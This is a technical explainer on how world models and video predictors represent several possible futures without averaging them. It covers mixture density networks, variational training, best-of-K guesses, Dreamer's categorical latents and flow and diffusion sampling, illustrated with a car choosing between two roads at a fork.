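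Their comparison with other driving models is also mixed. On six-second videos of turns, the continuous Orbis model had the best distance, 232. Two earlier token models, Cosmos and DrivingWorld, had distances of 317 and 335, although DrivingWorld had trained on the same dataset. Two earlier diffusion models, GEM and Vista, did worse, with 357 and 414. Towards the end of 20-second rollouts, the discrete Orbis model also beat all the earlier models. *Orbis 2* (2026) still divides driving models into discrete and continuous, and repeats the finding that continuous representations are less brittle and better over long rollouts.

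Neither result means that the better model has the right branch probabilities. The continuous model's rollouts from the same frames vary a good deal, but Mousakhan and colleagues write that the paths don't seem to follow the true distribution. On 10-second turns, about 56% of the real paths were close to a generated one, and 47% of the generated paths were close to a real one.

The chain rule works for continuous values as well as discrete tokens, provided that the model draws each value from a distribution instead of predicting its mean. Tianhong Li and colleagues did this for still images in *Autoregressive Image Generation without Vector Quantization* (2024), where a small diffusion network draws each continuous token given the ones before it. The continuous Orbis model draws a whole frame at a time, given the frames before it, and keeps the parts of the frame consistent by generating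 them all together.

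## How can a hidden variable stand for the branch that is taken?

A model can also choose a branch before it generates any part of the frame. It draws a value for a latent variable *z*, the unobserved input that LeCun uses to represent the choice of road. A network *f* then generates the whole frame in one pass from the past *x* and this value.

For the car's position, *z* needs only two values. Let *f*(*x*, 0) be −1 and *f*(*x*, 1) be +1. The distribution from which the model draws *z*, called the prior, gives these values probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. For any fixed *z* the network is still a point predictor, but this does no harm, because only one road is left to predict. Adding up over the values of *z* gives the full distribution:

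p(*y* | *x*) = Σ p(*z* | *x*) · p(*y* | *x*, *z*).

Every pixel depends on the same *z*, so the frame doesn't show two cars or none.

Training such a model is harder because no recording comes with a label for *z*. If a program drew *z* at random for each training video, it would have nothing to do with where the car went. Squared error penalises random variation, so the network would learn to ignore *z* and predict −0.4. That may be why Mathieu and colleagues saw no difference when they fed random noise to their predictor.

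Training therefore has to connect *z* with the outcome. It can consider every value of *z*, infer a value from the outcome with a second network, or try several values and correct only the best guess. Energy-based models instead search for the *z* that minimises an energy.

### Mixture density networks

Bishop's mixture density network, which learned both poses of the two-jointed robot arm, considers every value. Here *z* is the number *k* of a Gaussian in a mixture. The network outputs a weight π, a centre μ and a width σ for each Gaussian, and training minimises

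−ln Σ πₖ N(*y*; μₖ, σₖ²),

where the sum runs over all the Gaussians. Nobody has to say which one produced the outcome, because the formula itself assigns each of them a share of the responsibility:

*r*ₖ = πₖ N(*y*; μₖ, σₖ²) / Σ πⱼ N(*y*; μⱼ, σⱼ²).

Training pulls each centre towards the outcome in proportion to its share of the responsibility for that outcome. Suppose two Gaussians of width 0.5 start with equal weights at −0.2 and +0.2. When a car goes left, the first has 83% of the responsibility, and when a car goes right, the second does. They move apart until they reach the two roads, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If they started with identical centres and widths, both would move to −0.4, so they need slightly different starting points.

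David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber brought this method to world models in their 2018 paper *World Models*. Their encoder compressed each 64 × 64 pixel frame into a code of 32 numbers, according to the 2026 survey also titled *World Models*. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, then used a mixture of Gaussians to predict the next code. In a second experiment, they trained an agent entirely inside a model of the game *Doom* to dodge fireballs. The mixture could represent both possible outcomes, a monster firing or not firing.

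A mixture needs a separate component for each branch, which becomes impractical when several things are uncertain at once. Ten cars at ten separate forks have 1,024 possible futures, so the mixture would need 1,024 Gaussians, each centred on a complete future. A *z* made of ten binary variables can represent the same futures.

### Variational training

When *z* has too many values to list, a second network can look at the outcome and infer which values fit it. This is the idea of the conditional variational autoencoder, which has three parts:

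- The prior, p(*z* | *x*), predicts *z* from the past alone.
- The posterior, *q*(*z* | *x*, *y*), infers *z* from the past and the real outcome. It is available only in training.
- The decoder, p(*y* | *x*, *z*), predicts the outcome from the past and *z*.

All three learn together by maximising a lower bound on the probability of the outcome:

ln p(*y* | *x*) ≥ E[ln p(*y* | *x*, *z*)] − KL(*q*(*z* | *x*, *y*) ‖ p(*z* | *x*)).

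The first term, averaged over draws of *z* from the posterior, rewards accurate predictions. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the posterior is from the prior. It penalizes any information in *z* that the past didn't provide. The model needs this penalty because, after training, it has to draw *z* from the prior.

If the posterior at the fork identifies the road exactly, its KL divergence from the prior is −ln 0.7 = 0.36 for a car that goes left and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 for one that goes right. The average is 0.61, the same as the lowest possible cross-entropy for a language model at this fork. Any other prior probabilities would raise the average, so training moves the prior toward 0.7 and 0.3.

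### When the model ignores z, and when z copies the answer

The decoder is often a Gaussian of fixed width, which turns the first term into squared error. With a width of 1, this term is half the squared error. Ignoring *z* and predicting −0.4 gives an average loss of 0.42, half the mean squared error of 0.84, while using *z* to predict the correct road gives 0.61. The best solution is to ignore *z*, which makes the model a point predictor again.

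One remedy is to multiply the KL term by a weight β. With β = 0.1, the penalty for encoding the road in *z* is only 0.06, so using *z* lowers the total loss. But Denton and Fergus (2018) explain in *Stochastic Video Generation with a Learned Prior* that if the weight is too low, the posterior may copy the whole target frame into *z*. Training error then becomes very low, but predictions are poor because the prior can't supply such a copy.

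Babaeizadeh and colleagues found that their video model, SV2P, usually ended up ignoring *z* when trained in the straightforward way. To solve this, they first trained the predictor alone with random values of *z*, then added the posterior network with the KL term switched off, and finally raised the weight of the KL term slowly. They trained the model five times with this schedule and five times without it. Without it, the error varied a lot between runs and was only slightly lower than the deterministic model's, while the schedule gave a consistently much lower error.

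The posterior also had to take the future frames as input. When it received only past frames, the model ignored *z*, because *z* then contained nothing that the predictor couldn't already infer.

### What the early video models learned

SV2P mostly passed the test that its deterministic counterpart had failed, in which a shape moves in one of eight directions. Each draw of *z* gave a different movement, always within the range of possible directions, but some samples still averaged two or more directions. Babaeizadeh and colleagues think the posteriors for different directions overlapped, which made some values of *z* ambiguous.

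SV2P draws *z* from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. To show the car taking the right road at the fork in 30% of samples, the network could put it there whenever *z* is above 0.52. But a network's output usually changes smoothly with its input. If the car moves gradually from one road to the other as *z* goes from 0.42 to 0.62, about 7% of samples will show it between the roads.

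On real videos of a robot arm, when the models were not given the arm's commands, the best of three SV2P samples was on average better than the deterministic prediction. The best of 100 SV2P samples was also closer to the real video than the best of 100 from a faster version of Video Pixel Networks. SV2P's samples differed in how the arm and objects moved, while the pixel network's differed mostly in image noise. Some of that noise may come from drawing pixels independently, since the faster version generates many pixels in parallel.

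SV2P uses the same bell curve as its prior for every frame, whether the next moment is certain or not. Denton and Fergus improved on this with SVG, in which a network sets the centre and width of the curve from the frames so far. They tested it on videos of handwritten digits that move in a straight line until they hit a wall, then bounce off at a random speed and angle. A deterministic model's predictions were sharp up to the collision and blurry after it. SVG's predictions stayed sharp and showed the digits bouncing in different directions.

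Denton and Fergus also used these videos to check the probabilities. They measured the digits' speed and direction in many samples and compared the resulting distribution with the true one. Both distributions were narrow before a collision and broad after it, and they stayed similar for many frames. Across 500 test videos with synchronised movement, the learned prior widened when a digit hit a wall. This is better evidence about the probabilities than a best-of-100 score.

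In error-encoding networks, by contrast, a deterministic model first makes a prediction, and a second network compresses its error into a small *z*, as *A Review on Deep Learning Techniques for Video Prediction* describes. At the fork, this error shows which way the car went. To generate a new future, the original version reuses a *z* from a randomly chosen training video, regardless of what the present frame shows. Its predicted cars would therefore turn right as often as cars do in the training data overall, even at a fork where the odds are different.

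According to the review, latent-variable models of this period covered the possible outcomes but lacked realism. *Improved Conditional VRNNs for Video Prediction* (2019) found that SVG's predictions were still blurry in uncertain places, such as background that the robot arm had hidden. The paper's variational model scored clearly better than SVG on the bouncing digits.

### Training only the best guess

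The third method needs no posterior network. The model makes *K* guesses, and training corrects only the one closest to what happened. With two guesses, one can settle on the left road and the other on the right. When a car goes right, the right-hand guess is closer, so training doesn't move the left-hand guess towards the middle.

This doesn't always work. If one guess starts at 0 and the other at 5, the first is always closer, so it settles at −0.4 and the second never moves. If there are more guesses than branches, some guesses may duplicate each other. If there are too few guesses to cover every branch, the model can drop the rare branches. For example, if 1% of cars went straight on, to position 0, two guesses would stay very near the left and right roads, and neither would show a car going straight.

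A model can avoid a fixed list by making each guess from fresh random noise, which then serves as *z*. But this distorts the probabilities. Suppose every guess is on one of the two roads, and each goes right with probability *q*. The model makes an error only when all *K* guesses are on the wrong road, which has a probability of

0.7*q*ᴷ + 0.3(1 − *q*)ᴷ.

This is lowest when *q*/(1 − *q*) equals 0.3/0.7 raised to the power 1/(*K* − 1). With two guesses, the best *q* is the true value, 0.3. It rises to 0.45 with five guesses, 0.486 with 16, and 0.499 with 256. A model with many guesses therefore does best by dividing them almost equally, whatever the real odds.

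### DeltaTok and DeltaWorld

*A Frame is Worth One Token* (Kerssies, Berton and colleagues, CVPR 2026) applies this method to a world model that predicts features. It starts from DINO-world, a deterministic model. A pretrained vision network turns each frame into a grid of feature vectors (1,024 for a frame of 512 × 512 pixels), and DINO-world predicts the next grid. Predicting the whole grid for every guess would be slow.

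The tokeniser, DeltaTok, reduces the work by compressing the change between two frames' features into a single vector, called a delta token. A decoder rebuilds the new frame's features from the old frame's features and this token. The world model, DeltaWorld, takes the past delta tokens and a random vector, and outputs the next delta token in one pass. During training it makes 256 predictions for each example, and only the closest one counts towards the loss.

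In the main test, each model sees a few frames of a video and predicts the scene about 0.6 seconds later. A simple additional network then uses the predicted features to label parts of the scene, such as road or person, or to estimate distances. Labelling scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The table gives distance errors in metres. Models that can sample make 20 predictions. For these models, the first number is for the prediction whose features are closest to the real ones, and the number in brackets is for the average of all 20 sets of features.

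| Model | Labelling, varied videos (VSPW) | Labelling, street videos (Cityscapes) | Distance error, driving videos (KITTI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the last frame | 44.3 | 39.6 | 4.86 |
| DINO-world, deterministic | 47.9 | 49.8 | 4.07 |
| Cosmos, 12 billion parameters | 47.7 (45.5) | 53.3 (51.2) | 4.01 (4.14) |
| DeltaWorld | 50.1 (46.7) | 55.4 (51.3) | 3.88 (4.17) |
| Features of the real future frame | 58.4 | 70.5 | 2.79 |

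DeltaWorld's best prediction beat all the other models on every dataset. Part of its lead over Cosmos may come from the test, which scores features. Cosmos generates pixels, so its images first have to go back through the vision network. DeltaWorld's 20 predictions also took about 2,000 times less computation than those of Cosmos. The average of DeltaWorld's predictions was better than DINO-world's single prediction on street videos but worse on the other two datasets.

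Nobody can pick the best of 20 predictions before the future has happened, so the average score matters too. Kerssies and colleagues point out that when the best score is good but the average is poor, the samples may be noisy rather than plausible. They give an example in their comparison of different designs, which used smaller images and 16 guesses in training.

| Design | VSPW | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
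| Deterministic, full grid of features | 44.8 | 45.4 |
| Deterministic, delta tokens | 44.6 | 46.9 |
| Best of 16 guesses, full grid | 47.0 (39.4) | 46.8 (31.1) |
| Best of 16 guesses, one token for each whole frame | 45.7 (40.3) | 42.7 (35.5) |
| Best of 16 guesses, delta tokens | 46.8 (44.4) | 48.7 (45.5) |

With the full grid, training on the best guess raised the best score but sharply lowered the average. Many samples were degenerate, such as frames with the same label everywhere. A guess that never comes closest gets no correction, so little keeps it realistic. Delta tokens largely fixed this problem. Kerssies and colleagues attribute the improvement to a prediction of "no change" preserving the previous frame.

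Delta tokens also improved the deterministic model on street videos, so the version with delta tokens is a fairer baseline than the original. Compared with that baseline, training on the best guess raised the best score by 1.8 points and lowered the average by 1.4. As the team increased the number of guesses in training, the best score kept rising, while the average fell slightly and then levelled off at around 64 guesses.

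None of these scores tests the branch probabilities. The supplement to *A Frame is Worth One Token* acknowledges that nothing guarantees that the sampled futures occur with their true probabilities, or that the model makes varied use of its random inputs. The calculation for the fork suggests the distortion could be large. With 256 guesses, DeltaWorld's training would favour predicting a right turn for almost half the cars, when the true share is 30%.

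### Keeping to the same branch over time

A video should follow one branch for the whole trajectory. If a model redraws *z* independently for every frame, choosing one road with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, the car has a 42% chance of switching roads between one frame and the next. The chance that it stays on one road for ten frames is 0.7¹⁰ + 0.3¹⁰, or about 3%.

The simplest solution is to draw *z* once for each video. Babaeizadeh and colleagues tried both this and drawing a new *z* for each frame. On videos of people moving around a room, one *z* per video worked better, probably because each person keeps doing the same thing throughout. But a single *z* has to encode every random event in the video. On some datasets, predictions with a single *z* got worse on videos longer than those in training, while drawing a new *z* for each frame was more stable.

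Most later models, including the one in *Stochastic Future Prediction in Real World Driving Scenarios* (2022), draw a new *z* at every step and depend on earlier frames to keep the branch consistent. If the last frame clearly shows the car on the left road, the network can learn that *z* no longer affects the choice of road. SVG's learned prior helps because it can narrow as soon as the car has turned. DeltaWorld also draws a new random vector at each step and has its earlier delta tokens as a record.

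The last frame doesn't always show which branch was taken. Just after the driver starts to turn, the car may have moved only a centimetre, and later a lorry may hide it completely. In such cases, the model needs to store the value it drew for the hidden variable.

### PlaNet's two-part state

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, built such a memory into PlaNet, an agent that plans inside its world model. Their recurrent state-space model has a deterministic part *h* and a random part *z*. At each step it does the following:

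1. It computes *h*ₜ from the previous *h*, the previous *z* and the last action.
2. It draws *z*ₜ. In training, the draw comes from a posterior that sees the current frame. In a rollout, it comes from the prior p(*z*ₜ | *h*ₜ).
3. Decoders predict the frame and the reward from *h*ₜ and *z*ₜ.

Suppose the model samples "left" at the fork. The next *h* depends on that sample, so *h* can store the choice, and the prior can then give "left" a probability close to 1 for the rest of the rollout. This works even if no later frame shows the car. A language model similarly conditions each new token on the tokens it has already sampled.

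Each part makes up for a weakness in the other. With only *h*, the model would predict a single future, and a planner could easily exploit its errors. With only *z*, everything the model has to remember would pass through a random draw at each step. The model could in principle remove the randomness from some of the numbers in *z*, but Hafner and colleagues note that training may not find this solution.

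The full model did better than versions with only one of the parts on all six simulated control tasks tested, which included balancing a pole and making a two-legged figure walk. Without the random part, the agent didn't learn at all.

That result doesn't show that *z* represented separate branches. Hafner and colleagues suggest that either the tasks looked random to the agent because it couldn't see everything about the starting state, or the noise led the planner to choose safer actions. PlaNet's *z* was also a single Gaussian at each step, which makes two distinct outcomes awkward to represent.

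### Why DreamerV2 uses categories

PlaNet's successor, Dreamer, uses the same kind of world model but trains a policy on imagined rollouts instead of searching for a plan at every step. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) introduced the second version of Dreamer, which replaced the Gaussian *z* with 32 categorical variables, each with 32 possible values. The model samples each variable's value from a list of probabilities, much as a language model samples a token. Gradients can't pass through a sampled category, so training uses the gradient of the probabilities instead.

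DreamerV2 was the first agent to reach human-level performance on a set of 55 Atari games by learning entirely inside a separately trained world model. The version with categorical hidden variables scored higher than the version with Gaussian ones on 42 games, lower on 8 and about the same on 5. On a scale where 1 is a professional player's score, the median was 1.64 with categorical variables and 1.08 with Gaussian ones.

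Hafner and colleagues write that they don't know why categories work better, and offer four hypotheses. Two of them concern branches. The first is that categories suit sudden changes, such as an enemy disappearing or the player entering a new room. The second is that a categorical prior can fit the posterior better. If the posterior puts left-turning cars in one part of the latent space and right-turning cars in another, a single Gaussian prior has to cover both and the gap between them, which is the same problem as at the fork, but inside the model. A categorical prior can match the two groups exactly, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

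The other two hypotheses are that the sparse codes may generalise better and that categories may be easier to train, neither of which involves branches. We can't tell from the game scores which of these explanations is correct.

Although the 32 variables are independent given *h*, they can avoid the problem of image patches that don't fit together. The encoder learns what each variable stands for, whereas each patch is a fixed part of the picture. Training favours recording which branch is taken in only one variable, because recording it in two would double the KL penalty from 0.61 to 1.22.

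Changing the KL term mattered at least as much as the categories. Training can shrink this term by improving the prior or by making the posterior put less information into *z*, and the second pushes the model towards ignoring *z*. DreamerV2 therefore weights the prior's side of the term four times as heavily as the posterior's. Without this change, the median score fell to 0.84.

A model can still reach a lower loss by not using *z* when a branch affects few pixels. DreamerV2 did poorly at *Video Pinball*, and Hafner and colleagues suspect this is because the ball is a single pixel. Getting the ball wrong adds almost nothing to the image error, so training does little to make the model represent it.

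### Dreamer in 2026

The third version, DreamerV3, still combines a recurrent memory with categorical variables. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), it became the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the game *Minecraft* from scratch without human data. *DreamLander* (2026) uses DreamerV3 to control a planetary lander, and *NashDreamer* (2026) extends it to games in which players have hidden information.

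Much of the recent work keeps the random state and changes other parts of the model. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares DreamerV3 with two related models that replace its recurrent memory, one with a transformer and the other with a structured state-space model. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) describes two others, NE-Dreamer and R2-Dreamer, that learn from features of the frames instead of reconstructing the pixels.

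Tests of whether DreamerV3 represents the right branches are still limited. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) runs 500 rollouts from the same start with the same actions, sampling a new categorical state at each step. It compares the recorded trajectory with the average of the rollouts and with the closest rollout. As with DeltaWorld, neither comparison can show whether the branches have the right probabilities.

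Dreamer 4, the newest version of Dreamer, uses a different kind of model. Presented in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), it has 2 billion parameters and was the first agent to obtain diamonds in *Minecraft* purely from recorded play. Its world model is a transformer trained with an objective based on flow matching, according to the newsletter ArXivIQ (2025), in *[Dreamer 4] Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. In models of this kind, random noise can serve the same purpose as *z*. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the noise in a diffusion model as a high-level action, so that a planner can choose a future by choosing the noise.

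## How do diffusion and flow models produce one branch at a time?

Diffusion and flow models, whose starting noise serves as *z*, learn by minimising squared error, the same loss that makes a point predictor average the branches. They can avoid the average because they turn the noise into a frame over many small steps. At each step, the network makes a new prediction based on the partly formed frame, which increasingly resembles one branch.

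### Squared error without blur

Flow matching is the simplest of these methods, and *LiFT* (2026) sets out its usual form. For each training example, the program takes the real outcome *y*, draws a noise value *n* from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and picks a number *t* between 0 and 1. It then mixes the two:

*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*n* + *ty*.

Here *t* measures progress from noise to outcome, not time in the video. At *t* = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at *t* = 1 it is the real outcome. In between, it moves in a straight line with velocity *y* − *n*. A network *v* receives the mixture, the value of *t* and the past frames, which the formulas here leave out. It learns to predict the velocity by minimising

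E‖*v*(*x*ₜ, *t*) − (*y* − *n*)‖².

As always with squared error, the best prediction is a conditional mean. In this case it is the average velocity of all the examples that could have produced this mixture. Since *n* = (*x*ₜ − *ty*)/(1 − *t*), that average equals

(*ŷ* − *x*ₜ) / (1 − *t*),

where *ŷ* is the mean of *y* given *x*ₜ, or the network's best guess at the outcome. The velocity therefore points from the current position straight at the guess. To generate an outcome, the model draws fresh noise, moves it a short way in this direction, makes a new guess from the new position, and repeats until *t* = 1.

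Bayes' rule gives the guess at the fork. Without any evidence, the odds of the right road are 0.3 to 0.7. Seeing the mixture at *x*ₜ multiplies these odds by exp(2*tx*ₜ/(1 − *t*)²), so

*ŷ* = tanh(*tx*ₜ/(1 − *t*)² + ½ ln(0.3/0.7)),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to +1. At *t* = 0 the first term is zero, and the guess is −0.4 for any noise, just like a point predictor's. As *t* grows, a position slightly to the left or right becomes stronger and stronger evidence, and the guess moves to −1 or +1. The table follows two noise values, 0 and 1.

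| *t* | Position, starting from 0 | Guess | Position, starting from 1 | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | −0.40 | 1.00 | −0.40 |
| 0.25 | −0.10 | −0.44 | 0.69 | −0.12 |
| 0.5 | −0.26 | −0.73 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | −0.61 | −1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both values first move towards −0.4. But the second starts so far to the right that, halfway through, the right-hand road has a probability of 0.78. The second value then turns back and ends at +1.

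Paths on a line can't cross, so the noise values stay in order. The highest 30%, those above 0.52, end on the right road, which matches that road's true share exactly. *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (2026) states the general result that the exact mean velocity carries the noise to the true distribution, usually along curved paths.

The model needs this averaging to send the correct share of cars down each road. If the network minimised absolute error, its guess would always be the more likely road, so every noise value would start by moving toward −1. Only noise values above 1.30 would turn back, so the model would send just 10% of cars to the right. Porcher and colleagues found that absolute error did worse than squared error in a flow model of video.

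Each pixel starts from its own noise, but the network takes the entire partly formed frame as input at every step. If a faint car appears on the left road, the next guess strengthens it and weakens any car on the right, so the pixels settle on the same branch. The early guesses are still blurred mixes of the possible futures, as *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) explains, but the model uses them only to set the direction of the next step.

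### Why one step returns the average

A model that takes only one step outputs its first guess. It moves the noise *n* by the full velocity at *t* = 0, which is −0.4 − *n*, so it arrives at −0.4 whatever *n* was. The next table shows what a perfect network would produce at the fork with different numbers of equal steps. A sample counts as on a road if it is within 0.2 of that road.

| Steps | On the left road | On the right road | Between the roads |
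|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 39% | 3% | 58% |
| 4 | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| 8 | 72% | 28% | 0.1% |
| Unlimited | 70% | 30% | 0% |

Using too few steps also reduces the less likely branch's share of samples more than the likelier one's. With four steps, the left road already has its full share, but the right road is missing almost a quarter of its samples.

Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion for World Modeling*, demonstrated the effect of using a single denoising step in the video game *Boxing*. Their world model, DIAMOND, uses diffusion to generate each frame from the previous frames and the player's actions. Diffusion differs from flow matching mainly in how it mixes in noise, and *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) notes that both methods amount to learning a velocity.

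In *Boxing*, the agent controls the white player, so the model receives that player's actions as input but not the opponent's. With one denoising step, the model drew the opponent as a blur of several possible positions. With several steps, it drew a crisp opponent in one of them. The white player was in the correct place either way. This is unusually clean evidence because the same network blurred only the player whose actions it wasn't given.

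Alonso and colleagues used three denoising steps in their main experiments. For the ten games where DIAMOND did best, they also trained agents inside a version that used only one. The *Boxing* score fell from 86.9 to 41.9. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player's score, the average over the ten games fell from 3.05 to 1.96.

Averaging across branches can't explain all of these score changes. The score also fell in *Breakout*, from 132.5 to 50.8, although Alonso and colleagues describe that game as deterministic. In *Asterix* it rose from 3,699 to 6,687. The one-step scores come from a single training run per game, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

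What the network learns to predict also matters when sampling takes few steps. In an older form of diffusion, it predicts the noise. At the start of sampling, the input is almost all noise, so the network can do this well by copying its input, which gives little information about the frame. With ten steps or fewer, this version quickly drifted into unrealistic images. DIAMOND's network mostly predicts the clean frame when there is a lot of noise, and in *Breakout* it stayed stable for 1,000 frames even with one step.

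Agents trained in DIAMOND averaged a score of 1.46 across 26 games, compared with 1.05 for IRIS, an earlier token-predicting model. DIAMOND also ran its network 3 times per frame, compared with 16 for IRIS. Alonso and colleagues attribute the better scores to small details staying consistent, such as whether an object is an enemy or a reward, rather than to better coverage of possible futures.

### FlowWM and a world with every future listed

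Porcher and colleagues tested coverage directly by comparing FlowWM, their flow-matching model, with a point predictor that had the same architecture. Both models predict the features that DINOv3, a pretrained vision network, computes from each frame.

The first test uses an artificial world in which a red square and a blue ball move inside a box. When either object hits a wall, it bounces off normally or goes back the way it came, with equal probability. The models see 16 frames and predict the next 16, and a separate network reads the objects' positions from the predicted features. Because the rules are known, the team can list every possible future and measure two errors. The precision error is the average distance from each prediction to the nearest possible future, and the recall error is the average distance from each possible future to the nearest prediction.

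| Model | Precision error | Recall error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched point predictor | 15.7 | 18.8 | 17.1 |
| Earlier diffusion model of features | 14.5 | 14.3 | 14.4 |
| FlowWM | 4.35 | 4.28 | 4.31 |
| Features of the real future (oracle) | 1.01 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

A point predictor is bound to have a high recall error, since it makes only one prediction. Its precision error is more informative, because a model that picked one branch could have had a low precision error, but this one predicted positions far from any possible future.

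Porcher and colleagues rebuilt the earlier diffusion model from a paper by Walker and colleagues. It could also sample, but it was only slightly better than the point predictor, so sampling alone is not enough. Each patch of a frame has 384 feature values, and FlowWM needed a wide final section to predict a velocity for all of them, as well as more training on very noisy mixtures. The errors used to compare these models, like other measures of precision and recall, don't measure whether the branch probabilities are right.

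The second test uses driving videos from the Waymo Open Dataset. The models receive four frames and predict the next 1.2 seconds. An object detector then searches the predicted features for large vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. The scores are detection precision on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Best of 3 samples | Best of 6 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Matched point predictor | 15.2 | 15.2 |
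| Earlier diffusion model of features | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| FlowWM | 20.9 | 21.7 |
| Features of the real future (oracle) | 65.1 | 65.1 |

Best-of-three scoring favours models that can sample, since the point predictor makes the same prediction three times. FlowWM was also trained partly on the detector's errors, and without that training it scored 20.1. The team avoided the best-of-three problem by turning the predicted features back into video and measuring Fréchet Video Distance, which was 87.3 for FlowWM and 152.4 for the point predictor. However, this measure depends on sharpness as well as correct branches, and the gap between the models and the oracle's 65.1 shows how much of the real future they all miss.

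The detector training also shows what happens when a model's early guesses are judged as finished predictions. Running all 50 sampling steps during training would be slow, so Porcher and colleagues applied the detector to the current guess, *x*ₜ + (1 − *t*)*v*, which takes one run of the network. They weighted the detector's error by *t* raised to a power. With a power of 1, the early guesses counted for a lot and the score was only 12.4, below the point predictor's. With a power of 15, only the last guesses counted and the score was 20.9. Porcher and colleagues explain that the early steps settle the rough layout and that the detector constrains them too much. This fits the fork example, where the early guess is an average and so shouldn't contain a proper car for the detector to find.

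### Sampling only where the scene is uncertain

In many videos, most of the next frame has only one likely outcome, and a model that samples the whole frame can distort parts it could have predicted exactly. *Decoupled Drift-Diffusion World Models for Consistent Future Frame Prediction* (Arapin, Singh and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits sampling to the uncertain parts. The first of the two networks in its model, D3WM, predicts the mean and variance σ² of a single Gaussian for each location, and the variance shows where the car might be.

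The second network is a diffusion model that generates the frame. At each step, D3WM blends the partly denoised frame with an equally noisy version of the predicted mean. The mean gets a weight of (1 − σ²)λ, where λ is between 0 and 1 and depends on the step. Where the variance σ² is close to 0, the result stays near the mean. Where it is close to 1, the blend barely changes the diffusion model's output. At values in between, the blend still pulls the sample partly towards the mean.

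Arapin and colleagues compared the full model with its first network alone on videos of a robot arm handling objects on a table.

| Test | Mean only | Full D3WM |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR at the longest range (higher is better) | 22.76 | 21.91 |
| Change in a robot controller's planned path (lower is better) | 1.445 | 1.063 |
| Error of the action chosen from 32 (lower is better) | 0.038 | 0.022 |
| Time to evaluate one action | 4.9 ms | 2,643 ms |

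In the second test, a robot controller plans one path from the predicted frame and another from the real frame, and the score is the average distance between the two paths. In the third, the model predicts the result of each of 32 candidate actions, and the program picks the action whose predicted result looks most like the real later frame. The mean-only version did no better than picking at random, because its averaged prediction looked about equally close to the results of all the candidates. It had the best PSNR but did worse in both robot tests.

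D3WM's samples still took over 500 times as much computing time as its means. IRASim, a diffusion model that generates the whole sequence of frames together, took twice as long as D3WM's sampling but did better in the controller test, with 0.846. Arapin and colleagues attribute the better result to consistency over time. D3WM predicts each future frame separately, so at the fork it could show the car on the left road after one second and on the right road after two. It also assumes that only the given actions change the scene, which wouldn't be true in traffic.

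### Samples that fall between the branches

Near the end of sampling, the guess has to change sharply with position. At *t* = 0.9, the exact guess at the fork goes from −0.8 to +0.8 as the position shifts by only 0.024. Neural networks tend to learn a smoother function, which leaves some samples between the roads no matter how many steps the model takes.

In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers drawn from three narrow peaks, at 1, 2 and 3, then drew 100 million samples from it. Some samples fell between neighbouring peaks, where there was no training data. This happened less often with more training data, more steps or a wider gap between the peaks. When they replaced the network with the exact function it approximates, no samples fell between the peaks.

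The same problem can produce impossible images. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on pictures that contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon. About 5% of the pictures it generated contained two of the same shape, much like a frame with a car on both roads. A model trained on photographs of hands generated some hands with missing or extra fingers.

Such samples are often detectable because the network's prediction is still changing a lot in the last steps. In the three-peak test, discarding samples with unstable predictions removed 95% of the bad samples and kept 98% of the good ones. In the test on hands, it removed 80% of the bad samples and kept 81% of the good ones. A world model could use this check to reject some impossible futures, although it might also reject possible ones from rare branches.

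In *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026) confirmed the cause by deliberately making the learned function smoother, which put more samples between the peaks. They then penalized smoothness during training, which reduced implausible images by at most about 25%.

Chen (2025) argues in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* that smoothing is how these models create new data instead of repeating their training examples. At the fork, smoothing lets a model place a car anywhere along the left road, including positions that never occurred in training. But it can also lead the model to place a car between the roads.

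### Faster sampling can lose branches

Each step runs the network once, so FlowWM, which takes 50 steps, needs about 50 times as much compute per prediction as a point predictor with the same network. Developers who need fast video therefore look for ways to generate it in one to four steps.

One way is to train the network on a different target. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) describes models that learn the average velocity along the whole path from noise to outcome. This averages over time on a single path, not over branches. In the earlier example, the noise value 1 ends at +1, so its average velocity is 0, while the noise value 0 ends at −1, so its average velocity is −1. A perfect model of this kind could reach the correct road in one step. But as with SV2P, its output would have to jump from one road to the other at the noise value 0.52, which a smooth network can't do exactly.

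In *SubFlow*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested a one-step model on data with two common peaks and two rare ones. Ordinary flow matching with 100 steps covered all four. The one-step model produced mostly the common peaks, and some of its samples fell between peaks.

Lin and colleagues attribute the missing peaks to squared error, which they say favours common outcomes however many steps the model takes. This can't be right in general, because in the fork example the exact mean velocity sends the full 30% of samples down the rarer road. Their own 100-step result is also evidence against it. The missing peaks more likely come from errors in what the network learned. Their remedy, which is still useful, is to sort the training data into clusters and give the network the cluster's number as a labelled hidden variable. On a large image collection, this raised a one-step model's recall from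 43.5% to 48.8%.

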